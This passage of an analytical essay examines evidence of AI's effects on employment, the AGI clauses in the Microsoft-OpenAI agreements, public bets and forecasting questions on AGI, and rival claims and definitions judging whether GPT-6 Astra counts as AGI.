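The best recent evidence comes from comparing occupations. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used payroll records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, and found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 whose jobs involve many tasks that AI can do. The paper's August 2026 revision, which uses data on millions of workers up to June, puts the gap at 19%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and there is no sign of widespread displacement across the economy.

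Some details fit the theory that AI is responsible. The gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, and the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to help with them. The gap also remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms or allow for rising interest rates. But the gap shrinks when they allow for education, some of the trends began before generative AI, and national surveys show a smaller effect. The researchers describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused.

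The 19% is the employment gap between two groups of young workers, not the share of them who lost their jobs. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed occupations and 100 in less exposed ones. If ten move from the first group to the second, the exposed group has 90 workers and the other has 110. The exposed group is now 18% smaller than the other, even though all 200 people still have jobs. The gap is larger than the loss because AI has also changed employment in the comparison group.

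*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates in summer 2026. It used a government survey to compare them with older graduates and with young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the unemployment rate but didn't change the conclusion. Part of the reason may be that a graduate who becomes a shop assistant because nobody is hiring junior programmers adds to the gap in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* but not to unemployment.

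Fairlie and Wu's comparison could also miss an effect of AI. If AI made it equally hard for recent and older graduates to find work, the difference between them would be zero. The starting year is also a problem, because the pandemic disrupted hiring so much that no recent year is normal. Researchers have no identical country without AI to compare with the United States, but they could randomly give some firms access to AI and compare their hiring with that of other firms. This would show the effect on those firms, but if they grew by taking customers from their rivals, the difference between the two groups would be a poor measure of the effect on total employment.

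Even a perfect estimate of AI's effect on jobs would measure how people use AI rather than what it can do. The Census Bureau's business survey found that only 25.0% of American workplaces used AI in late 2026, although the share was above 60% in computing and publishing. Goldman's analysts said in August that the effects on hiring were still "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers" (Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). This pattern might have come from an AI that could do most work or from one that could do only some customer service and design.

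A more informative survey would return to employers six months after each layoff and ask who or what is now doing the work. An answer of "an AI, with no more checking than the employee needed" would be evidence that AI can do that job. If the remaining staff had taken over the work, or nobody had, the layoff would be little evidence of what AI can do, whatever reason the company gave at the time.

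## What happened when contracts and bets depended on the definition?

The parties to a contract or a bet need resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether an event has happened, because one of them may have to pay the other. Complete criteria specify who decides, on what evidence and by what date. For almost seven years, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI, and for most of that time the public didn't know the criteria.

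### A licence that stopped at AGI

When Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. OpenAI needed a lot of money for computing, but its mission was to make AGI benefit everyone. Licensing only these earlier technologies let it raise money without promising AGI to a single company. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI could also withhold the early technology if licensing it would go against the mission.

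The announcement did not specify a test or a judge. It described an AGI as a system that could master a field "to the world-expert level", and master more fields than any one person, a much higher standard than the definition in OpenAI's charter. The contract stayed private until May 2026, when it became an exhibit in a lawsuit. According to The Verge's *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, it uses the charter's definition with "systems" changed to "a system", so a collection of narrow programs that together did most work would probably not have counted. The rest of the definition was still vague.

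According to *Complaint* (Musk, 2024), the filing that began co-founder Elon Musk's legal fight with OpenAI, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit would decide whether AGI had been reached. The board's own organisation had a large stake in the answer, because a "yes" would have let OpenAI keep its most valuable technology for itself, while Microsoft stood to gain from a "no". The Information reports that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this arrangement in 2019 because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy.

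### The $100 billion test

In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement had added a financial condition. As Willison quotes the report, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the requirement to outperform humans. Neither company had published the agreement. The reports relied on documents OpenAI had given investors, and they don't make clear who would have judged whether a system had this ability.

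The condition favoured Microsoft. OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029, so it would have struggled to argue that its systems could earn $100 billion.

The number probably came from what OpenAI owed its investors rather than from any theory of intelligence. California Insider, reporting on the trial of Musk's lawsuit, describes a January 2023 Microsoft memo that put the company's target return at $92 billion on a $13 billion investment. The target would rise with inflation and by a further 20% a year from 2025. Four 20% increases alone would take it to about $191 billion. If the AGI threshold rose with that target, a system could meet it one year and miss it the next without getting any worse.

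The test made sense as protection for investors, who could expect their money before they lost access to the technology. Profit is also easier to check than intelligence, since auditors already check it. But it is a poor measure of AGI. Apple made about $94 billion in its 2024 financial year, largely by selling phones, and a narrow AI product might make as much. Also requiring the system to outperform humans would exclude such a product, but the judges would then have to argue over the charter's wording again.

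An AGI might also fail the test. Suppose three companies released equally capable AGIs, each doing $300 billion worth of work a year. If competition pushed prices down to the cost of running the computers, customers would keep nearly all of the value, and perhaps none of the companies would ever earn $100 billion.

The word "ability" weakens the definition's advantage of being easy to check, because a company's accounts show what its systems have earned, not what they could earn. If OpenAI had announced that a new model could bring in $100 billion over the next decade, its evidence would have been a business forecast. Waiting until the model had earned the money would have removed the need for a forecast but delayed the decision by years.

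### The expert panel

By mid-2025, OpenAI's executives thought they were close to declaring AGI, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Slashdot summarised, and the companies were in bitter negotiations over the term. Reuters judged in *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* that the secrecy of the agreement and the sums involved made a contractual dispute almost inevitable.

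In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft published new terms. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent expert panel would have to verify the claim (OpenAI, 2025). This was an improvement because neither company would have the final say. But in the announcement, the companies didn't say who would choose the experts, what evidence they would consider or how many of them had to agree. They also mentioned only a declaration by OpenAI, so Microsoft apparently couldn't start the process.

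Verification would have ended several of Microsoft's rights:

- its share of OpenAI's revenue
- its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and to offer access to the models through its Azure cloud service
- its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would end in 2030 anyway

OpenAI therefore still had strong reasons to want a finding that it had reached AGI. Microsoft mostly gained if there was no such finding, though less than before, because it would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 even if they were AGI. But a declaration of AGI by OpenAI would help Microsoft in one way, by ending the limits on how much computing power it could use to try to build AGI with OpenAI's technology.

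The Decoder pointed out that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" two months before signing. In March 2025, OpenAI had written that it no longer expected a sudden transition, and that the first AGI would be one step among many towards more useful systems. If OpenAI is right, two competent panels could have picked dates for the arrival of AGI that were several years apart, and years of revenue payments would have depended on which date was used.

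When OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon in February 2026, it and Microsoft confirmed in a joint statement that their own deal still stood. The statement included the line "AGI definition and processes are unchanged" (OpenAI, 2026). That may have reassured investors, but the companies still hadn't published the definition.

### Replacing AGI with a date

Two months later, the companies made the question irrelevant to the payments. Under the April 2026 terms, OpenAI pays Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue as before through 2030, up to a fixed total. These payments are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive (OpenAI (2026)). The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison took it to mean the clause was dead, as did Field in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed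 AGI agreement is dead*.

Under these terms, nobody has to decide whether a system is AGI. Checking the payments requires only dates and accounts, and neither company can change the payments by declaring or denying AGI. When Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" in September 2026, the remark had no obvious effect on what OpenAI owed Microsoft. A year earlier, lawyers might have argued over whether it was a declaration of AGI.

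A date gives more certainty, but it cannot keep AGI from being controlled by one company, as the 2019 licence would have let a nonprofit board do. The companies had already given up most of this protection in October 2025, when they extended Microsoft's rights to models built after AGI.

### The claim that GPT-4 was AGI

In a complaint filed in February 2024, Musk asked a California court to rule that GPT-4 was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. He asked for the same ruling on Q*, a model OpenAI was reportedly developing. Musk had founded a rival AI company, xAI, and wasn't a party to the licence.

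Musk's lawyers relied mostly on exam results to argue that GPT-4 was AGI. The model had scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam and the 99th on a verbal test for graduate school applicants, and 77% on an exam for advanced sommeliers. The lawyers also quoted Microsoft researchers, who had called GPT-4 an "early (yet still incomplete)" version of AGI.

This was weak support for a claim about most economically valuable work. A wine exam can assume that its candidates can taste wine, which GPT-4 couldn't do. The researchers also described GPT-4 as "incomplete", which weakens the claim as much as their word "early" supports it. The complaint made a better point about who should decide whether AGI had arrived. OpenAI had replaced most of its board after Altman's brief dismissal in November 2023, and Musk argued that the new members lacked the expertise and independence to make that decision.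 The expert panel could have resolved that objection if the companies had appointed suitable people.

OpenAI called the lawsuit "frivolous" and "incoherent", as Fortune (2024) reported. Musk withdrew it in June 2024, before the court ruled on GPT-4, and sued again in federal court that August. The second complaint, which HackerNoon published, still cited OpenAI's definition of AGI, but by the trial in spring 2026 the case was about whether OpenAI had broken its promises as a charity. The Information reports that AGI was always in the background but hardly came up directly. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told jurors that "this isn't a technical case".

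On May 18, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted their advisory verdict (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)). The finding applied to the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, so the jury did not decide the claim that Microsoft had helped with the breach, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but an appeal over the filing deadline wouldn't require a court to define AGI either.

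### A bet on ten tasks

People who bet on AGI can choose their criteria without having billions of dollars at stake. On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, published the terms of a bet. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of these ten tasks by the end of 2027 (Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*):

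1. Watch a new film, follow the plot, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions.
2. Read new novels and reliably answer questions about the plot, characters and motives.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without made-up facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
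6. Reliably write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines for someone who isn't an expert.
7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays.
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries.
10. Translate mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

For tasks 7 to 9, the AI must work with little or no human involvement. Marcus and Brundage agree that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence that the AI is general. They left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so the result wouldn't depend on robots.

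The pass mark is harder to reach than it looks, because an AI that did the first six tasks perfectly would still need two of the last four, which Marcus and Brundage describe as pushing the limits of the most proficient humans. Even if one of those two was translating proofs, the other would have to be a prize-worthy book, screenplay or discovery. One reader objected that these tasks go well beyond AGI, since very few people could do any of them.

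Judges whom both men accept will decide the bet, with broad discretion and months to deliberate if necessary. The ten tasks can't require ten completely separate systems, but some tailoring is allowed. The judges are supposed to consider what is feasible with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task, even if nobody has tried it. This keeps Brundage from losing just because no company chose to work on a task such as writing obituaries. But the judges, like anyone applying the $100 billion test, may therefore have to estimate what a system could have done.

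Two of the tasks have already needed clarification. Obituaries must now match those in the New York Times in length and quality. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about task 10, the rules changed to require the AI to correctly translate all 20 papers in a set covering different areas of mathematics. The papers' proofs may rely only on results that are in existing computer libraries, or that the AI can connect to those libraries by reading a limited number of extra pages, which the published rule still gives as "N [TBA]". The new version is clearer but very strict, since an AI with a 95% chance of success on each paper would get all 20 right only about 36% of the time.

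Brundage staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, which makes sense only if he was at least 91% confident of winning. In early January 2025, the forecast on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* was a 17% chance that he would win, but that forecast is too old to be much use now.

The bet is still open, and some of the hardest tasks now seem more achievable. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proposed proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, as relayed by the AGI Society, an internal model produced the proof and GPT-6 Astra then formalised and verified it. If so, AI can probably do something like task 10. The judges would have to decide whether any mathematical proof satisfies task 9, since there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results are also encouraging for task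 4, though simple grid games are a small sample of "almost any new video game".

### Forecasting questions

Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, has two main questions about when AGI will arrive. For the easier one, about "weakly general AI", a single system must be able to:

- hold a conversation well enough to win the Loebner Silver Prize, a version of the Turing test
- work out what pronouns refer to in a set of tricky sentences called Winograd schemas
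- score at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams
- learn the 1984 Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play

People disagree about how many of these criteria AI has met, even though they look precise. According to Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026), Mollick drew attention in March to a claim that only the Atari game remained. According to that claim, GPT-4.5 had passed the conversation test, GPT-3 the pronoun test and GPT-4 the exam, but the question requires one system to do everything. A newer model could probably pass all three, but someone would have to test it.

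The limit on SAT exams is a bigger problem. Developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the internet, which very likely includes more than ten SAT exams, and they rarely publish a full list of what they used. Under a strict reading, a model with a perfect score could fail because it had seen too many exams in training, and outsiders couldn't check. A capable model could also fail the conversation test if a judge asked both participants for something that AI companies forbid their models to produce. A refusal would reveal which participant was the machine, but because of the company's policy rather than a lack of ability.

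The harder question, Barnett's (2020) *When will the first general AI system be devised*, requires a two-hour conversation test in which participants can send text, images and audio and judges try to expose the machine. A copy with the same title on Manifold, a prediction market, adds that at least some humans must be able to meet every criterion. The system also has to answer questions on many subjects, solve programming problems and assemble a complicated model car. The model car is a useful check on physical skill, but it means that an AI that did all the world's office work would fail if it couldn't control robot hands.

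In late October 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was September 2027 for the easier question and November 2030 for the harder one. Both medians have moved later at times. In February 2025, the harder question's median was April 2030, and eight months later it was October 2033. Between October 2025 and June 2026, the easier question's median slipped from August 2027 to June 2028, although AI was improving quickly. Besides predicting when AI will be good enough, forecasters have to predict when somebody will run the tests and when Metaculus will accept the results.

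By October, a quarter of the probability in the forecast for the easier question was on dates before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Some of this may come from people who hadn't updated their forecasts, but others may have thought a system had already met the criteria and that Metaculus would eventually recognise it.

### Easy to judge or worth judging?

Criteria are easiest to judge when they depend on what people say. Metaculus once asked whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of its release. Anyone could read OpenAI's announcements and see that the answer was no, but that was not evidence of what GPT-5 could do. Even questions like this can be hard to settle. In September 2026, Brockman said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there", which could be read as a claim by OpenAI or as its president's own opinion.

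Tests of specific tasks provide more information about ability, but they can miss what people wanted to know. Success at the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* was a sign that a system could explore and plan, but it stops being a good sign if developers train a system specifically to play the game. On Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders put the chance that the harder Metaculus question would prove too weak at 76% in April 2026, but very few people had traded, so the estimate is weak evidence. The market's outcome depends on whether its creator feels comfortable calling the winning system AGI, so even this check of the detailed criteria relies on personal judgement.

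Relying on judgement from the start can fail if people don't trust the judges. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* was to be resolved by agreement among "industry experts", and one trader refused to bet because they considered the experts biased. Narrow questions can also be hard to resolve. Metaculus' *2018 Winograd Schema AI challenge* (2016) was about progress in a single contest, and Metaculus still had to resolve it as "Ambiguous".

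How much discretion judges can have depends partly on what the loser stands to lose. Marcus and Brundage have both promised to donate their stakes whatever happens, so the loser gives up only the right to choose a charity. With so little at stake, they can let judges decide what "Pulitzer-calibre" means. Legg has even less to lose on his forecast of Minimal AGI by 2028, which has no panel. When billions of dollars depend on the verdict, each side has a reason to contest every vague word and to try to influence who sits on the panel.

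The parties could find these disagreements early by asking the judges to classify a few imaginary systems before anyone signs. One system might outperform accountants but need its work checked every week, while another might do every office job at twice the cost of a person. If the judges disagreed about whether these were AGI, the parties could rewrite the criteria before either knew which answer would cost it money.

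## Has AGI already arrived, and is that a useful question?

People who know the field well have claimed since 2023 that AGI is here, but they have meant quite different things by it. Greg Brockman later welcomed reporters to "the AGI era", though by then OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depended on whether he was right.

### The claims

The oldest of these claims is the best argued. In a 2023 essay, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued that AGI had arrived because language models could do things they hadn't been directly trained to do. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Agüera y Arcas still held this view in September 2026. He thinks people confuse how general a system is with how good it is. The first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman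 at arithmetic but narrow.

Predicting the next word is a broader task than it may sound, because a model can't do it well without picking up grammar and a lot of knowledge about the world. After that, there is no fixed list of things people can ask of it. Human brains seem to separate language from reasoning, since people who lose their speech after brain damage can still do maths or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean separation.

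A definition of AGI based only on the range of tasks a model attempts is close to what "general" meant when researchers adopted the term to distinguish their work from narrow AI. But a model that attempts every job and does them all poorly would meet this definition, so an employer or a government would learn very little from hearing that AGI had arrived.

Dean Ball's claim that Claude Opus 4.5 met the Charter definition was bolder, because attempting the work isn't enough to meet that definition.

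Jensen Huang has said at least twice that AGI has arrived. In March 2026, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when an AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that Huang answered, "I think we've achieved AGI," and pointed out that Fridman hadn't said the company must keep its value. Passing that test would depend on investors as much as on the AI, since a start-up can briefly be worth $1 billion if enough investors are excited about it. In September, Huang wrote that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra. Fortune (2026) adds that he put the number of Nvidia chips used to train it at 100,000, after deleting a post that said 300,000. AGI can't have arrived with Astra if it already existed in March, so Huang was presumably using a different definition by September.

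Brockman was more careful. In an interview with Stratechery recorded before the launch, he said that the model to cross "most people's AGI threshold" might be Astra, its predecessor or its successor. At the launch he said "I think we're there" but left readers to decide, as The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports. He was especially impressed by Astra's use of computers. Earlier systems usually needed a purpose-built connection to each program, whereas Astra can work from the screen with a mouse and keyboard, as a person does.

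A survey could check a claim about most people's threshold for AGI, because the claim is about opinion. Respondents might need the term explained, though, since according to Todd only 10% of the public know what the letters "AGI" stand for.

### The replies

Within hours, Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and asked whether he had a financial incentive. Huang did, since Nvidia sells AI chips. That is a good reason to want someone else to check his claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. Marcus also has a much smaller stake in the question through his public bet against Miles Brundage.

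*AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, in turn accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus helped to write the definition behind the AGI Score, but Forrester complains that he then switched to the ten tasks in his bet, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence. The complaint is partly fair, because a Pulitzer-calibre book is a lot to ask of a general intelligence. But Marcus and Brundage published the ten tasks in December 2024, so Marcus can't have invented them to exclude Astra.

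Marcus made a better objection with Quattrociocchi and Capraro before Astra came out. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* argues that people mistake high benchmark scores for flexibility in the real world. Epoch AI's test on its own work supports this view, since Astra did well on ordinary benchmarks but its output would have needed revision on every task in the test.

Todd and Cotra were more specific about what was missing from the models of early 2026. Todd thought they were worse than almost everyone at managing anything that took more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom. Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence, pointed to learning on the job and flexible long-term memory. A common defence of the claim that AGI has arrived is that the raw intelligence is already there and only needs the right software around it. Todd doubts this, but says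 that even if it is true, nobody has built the software, so AGI isn't here yet. That seems to answer the claim that AGI has arrived, but not the claim that it is close.

Some of Todd's other examples soon became outdated. Todd listed simple web navigation among the things models often got wrong, and months later Brockman presented computer use as Astra's main advance. Any argument that AGI has not arrived will need constant updating if it relies on a list of model failures.

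Toby Walsh, chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, confidently predicted that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He is probably right, since even the later GPT-6.2 Astra got some of the simple prompts in Humanity's First Exam wrong. But such failures rule out AGI only if the definition doesn't let a system make up for them with strengths elsewhere.

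Ben Goertzel's reply is weaker evidence against the arrival of AGI than he seems to have intended. He told Musser that Astra only did faster what he could do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. If Astra could match an experienced researcher at whatever he gave it, it would be near human level by many current definitions. The missing spark matters only if AGI requires unusual creativity, which Demis Hassabis's Einstein Test demands but OpenAI's charter does not.

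Other critics thought the claim was unproven rather than false. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that no definition or measure of AGI was stable enough to judge Astra against. Johnson also asked why economic value should set the threshold, since it favours paid output over things like care and ethical judgement.

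### Astra against twelve definitions

Johnson is right that there is no single agreed standard, but the existing definitions can still be considered one at a time. The table does this for GPT-6 Astra, the version Brockman and Huang were talking about.

| Definition | Best evidence on GPT-6 Astra | Verdict | What the verdict turns on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging AGI (2023 levels) | Strong results in maths, science, coding and computer use | Met | Whether matching unskilled people at many tasks is enough |
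| Competent AGI (2023 levels) | The same results, but no comparison with skilled adults on a broad list of tasks | Undecided | Which tasks are on the list |
| Minimal AGI (Legg) | No test of the tasks that most people typically do | Undecided | How many mistakes are acceptable |
| Charter definition, all work | Work in need of revision on every Epoch task; no evidence on physical work | Not met | Whether physical work counts |
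| Charter definition, desk work only | The same Epoch result, from 11 tasks at one organisation | Undecided | How much checking a "highly autonomous" system may need |
| Forecasting Research Institute's definition | The same Epoch result | Not met | Whether one weak occupation is enough to fail |
| AGI Score of 100% | No published score | Undecided | Whether saved notes count as long-term memory |
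| Learning any skill as efficiently as people (ARC Prize) | Fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels in short games | Undecided | Whether short games can stand in for skills that take years |
| Turing test | Results for earlier GPT models only | Undecided | Whether an earlier model's pass carries over |
| Eight of Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | Formalised a major proof; judges haven't ruled on any task | Undecided | What "Nobel-calibre" and "Pulitzer-calibre" mean |
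| Ability to earn $100 billion | No such profit so far | Undecided | Whether a forecast of profits counts |
| World growth of 10% a year | No sign of it | Not met | Whether people must already be using the AI widely |

Astra meets one definition and fails three, and eight are undecided. Brockman and Huang are right under at least one published definition, but ChatGPT met the same one in 2023, so it doesn't support dating the AGI era from Astra. To show that AGI began with Astra, they would need it to meet one of the undecided definitions, and nobody has run the necessary test for most of those.

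Even where the verdict is "undecided", one answer can be more likely than the other. Judging by Epoch's results, Astra probably falls short of the Charter definition even for desk work, though Epoch had dropped a task that models could already do. The chances are closer to even for Competent AGI, because its definition doesn't mention autonomy.

A system's AGI Score depends partly on what counts as memory, which is disputed. Brockman told Stratechery that whether a system stores memories in its weights or on a scratchpad is a detail, and that what matters is whether it learns from people and adapts to them. If graders accepted that, Astra might earn points for long-term storage that GPT-5 didn't get, but it would still need full marks on everything else.

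The table omits some ideas because they can't be used to decide whether Astra is AGI. Legg and Hutter's formula has no threshold for AGI. The Einstein Test requires a model trained without any material on relativity, and Astra's training data surely included a great deal of it.

### Why results from different systems can't simply be pooled

The table would make a stronger case for AGI if each row could use the best result from any system. GPT-4.5 has passed a Turing test, Claude Fable 5 has completed freelance projects, and Astra has learned unfamiliar games. But an unreleased internal OpenAI model produced the Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra only formalised and verified it, so the AGI Society didn't count the discovery among Astra's demonstrated abilities.

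Suppose a definition requires ten abilities. One system has the first six, another has the fifth to the eighth, and a third has the last four. Together they cover all ten, but no single system has more than six. Counting their abilities together would drop the requirement that a single system be general, as Nilsson's employment test does.

Pooling also makes a lucky pass more likely. If ten systems each have a 10% chance of passing a test by a fluke, the chance that at least one will pass is 65%. Anyone who reports only the best result on each test will include some of these flukes.

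Results for an earlier model in the same family are better evidence, but they don't always apply to the newer model. The AGI Society's entry for Astra on the Turing test relies on earlier GPT models. Astra could probably pass too, but developers change how their models talk and what they refuse to discuss, and either change could reveal that a model is a machine. Brockman says some of the detailed instructions OpenAI wrote for its earlier models make Astra perform worse, so a set-up that worked before may need testing again.

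The only fair way to combine systems is to connect them and test the combination. If OpenAI sold an assistant that recognised a hard mathematical problem, passed it to the internal model and made good use of the answer, the assistant would deserve the credit. It would have to do this without a person choosing the model for each question. The plural "systems" in OpenAI's charter arguably allows looser combinations, but a collection that needs a person to sort its work is hard to describe as "highly autonomous".

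### Is AGI relative to a choice of tasks?

The mathematical paper *The Relativity of AGI* suggests that verdicts like those in the table depend on unstated choices, and that calling a system AGI without stating them has no definite meaning. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, treats AGI as a relation between a system and several other things:

AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B)

- A is the agent, meaning the AI system.
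- T is the set of tasks it might face.
- μ is how likely each task is to come up.
- Π is how well the agent does on a task.
- B is its budget of computing, memory, time, examples and tools.

An agent qualifies if it satisfies nine conditions. The first is breadth:

P(Π ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here θ is the pass mark for a task and δ is the share of tasks the agent may fail. If θ is the median professional's standard and δ is 0.1, the agent must reach that standard on at least 90% of tasks drawn at random from μ. The other conditions cover adapting to a new task, benefiting from earlier ones, combining skills, coping with small changes, pursuing goals, using tools, judging its chances of success, and keeping to its constraints.

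Majumdar proves that the same agent can qualify under one mix of tasks and fail under another. The proof uses two extreme mixes, one containing only a task the agent does well and the other only a task it does badly. These are enough for the proof, but they don't show that any two sensible mixes would give different results. For example, an AI that did all desk work superbly would qualify on both an accountant's tasks and a lawyer's.

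Majumdar also says that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can make an agent no longer qualify as AGI. This is true only for an agent close to the limit. Suppose an agent is allowed to fail 10% of tasks and fails 3%. If 5% of the mix is replaced by tasks that it always fails, its failure rate rises to just under 8%, and it still qualifies. More than 7% of the mix would have to be replaced this way to disqualify it.

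### What the undecidability proof rules out

The paper's most striking result is that no computable procedure can certify AGI. Majumdar gets it from Rice's theorem, which is about what a program can work out from another program's code. The reasoning behind the theorem goes like this:

1. Suppose someone has a perfect certifier, a program that reads the code of any agent and always answers correctly whether it is AGI.
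2. Take any program P, and write a new agent that runs P first. If P finishes, the agent goes on to behave exactly like some known AGI.
3. If P never finishes, the agent never does anything, so it isn't AGI.
4. The certifier's answer about the new agent would therefore reveal whether P finishes.
5. Turing proved that no program can work this out for every P, so the perfect certifier can't exist.

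This rules out a method that is right about every possible agent, including those built to defeat it, but it doesn't rule out being right about one agent. For example, a program that prints "hello" and then stops will clearly finish. Similarly, people could have excellent evidence about Astra without a method that works for every possible agent.

The argument also fits badly with Majumdar's own definition, which includes a time limit. If an agent is still running P when its time runs out, it has failed the task. With a finite list of tasks and a time limit on each, testers could in principle run the agent on all of them and count its successes. That might take far longer than anyone has, but the count would still be computable.

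In a further theorem, Majumdar argues that no finite set of test results can settle whether an agent is AGI for every possible mix of tasks. This is plausible because no realistic sample can distinguish an agent that fails 10% of tasks from one that fails 10.001%, but most cases aren't so close. If an agent failed 15 of 500 tasks drawn at random from the right mix, we could be 95% confident that its true failure rate was below 5%, well below a limit of 10%. The hard part is drawing tasks at random from the right mix, which is also a practical problem for GDPval and the Remote Labor Index.

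Majumdar concludes that an AI couldn't certify its own generality or a successor's, and that self-improvement plans that rely on such certificates are ill-posed. But a plan could rely on strong test results instead, as engineers do with most machines.

The paper's argument is more persuasive as a rule for stating claims. Majumdar calls AGI timelines "category errors" when nobody has specified the tasks and the evaluation method. By this standard, the Forecasting Research Institute's forecast makes sense and Huang's post doesn't, because the forecast names the tasks, the workers and the permitted cost.

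### Who gets to decide?

If the verdict depends on which tasks and standards are chosen, it matters who chooses them. In June 2026, Aguilera Briones proposed a framework for judging claims about AGI. It scores each definition on five criteria for how well the definition could settle a public dispute. It also includes an audit of who wrote the definition, what they stand to gain, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can verify it, and who may change the rules.

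When Aguilera Briones applied it to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks, only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on levels of capability, psychological tests or learning did not. The economic definitions could not settle the claim without evidence of AI replacing workers, and the last group, the sceptics, refused to answer yes or no. One person chose the definitions and did the scoring, so it would be worth checking whether others get the same results.

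The audit is the more useful part for the dispute about Astra. OpenAI wrote the Charter definition, can change it, built the system and sells it. A safety standard written by the firm it regulates would look suspect even if it were technically sound, and Aguilera Briones thinks the same applies here. The critics need the same scrutiny. ARC Prize also wrote its own definition and designs the tests for it, and it would have less to do if everyone agreed that AGI had arrived.

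Aguilera Briones doubts that better evidence would end the argument, because "intelligence" is a term of praise as well as a description. People can agree about everything Astra does and still disagree about whether it deserves to be called intelligent.

### The case for dropping the term

Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argued in 2025 that the field shouldn't treat AGI as its "north-star" goal. They worry that the shared term creates an illusion of consensus among people who want different things, and that the promise of a general system encourages developers to put off hard decisions about what a technology is for. They would prefer researchers to pursue several specific goals and to give more people a say in choosing them.

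This is a good argument against using AGI to plan research. A team that sets out to "build AGI" can't tell from the phrase whether to work on memory, robotics or the cost of computing. The argument is less persuasive against using the term in forecasts or regulation, where people may want to discuss a very broad system because its breadth worries them.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also writing in 2025, object instead that AGI isn't a milestone. An atomic explosion is unmistakable and has immediate consequences. They expect nothing comparable from AGI, because AI's economic effects depend on firms and institutions slowly changing how they work. On this view, a company's announcement of AGI gives businesses or governments no particular reason to act right away.

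The autumn of 2026 fits their account so far. American unemployment was still low two months after Brockman and Huang made their announcements. But this is weak evidence, because Astra meets few of the definitions describing systems that anyone would expect to have large effects. If Todd is right that a sufficiently general AI could speed up its own development, there may be a real threshold at which progress accelerates, even if nobody can identify the day it was crossed.

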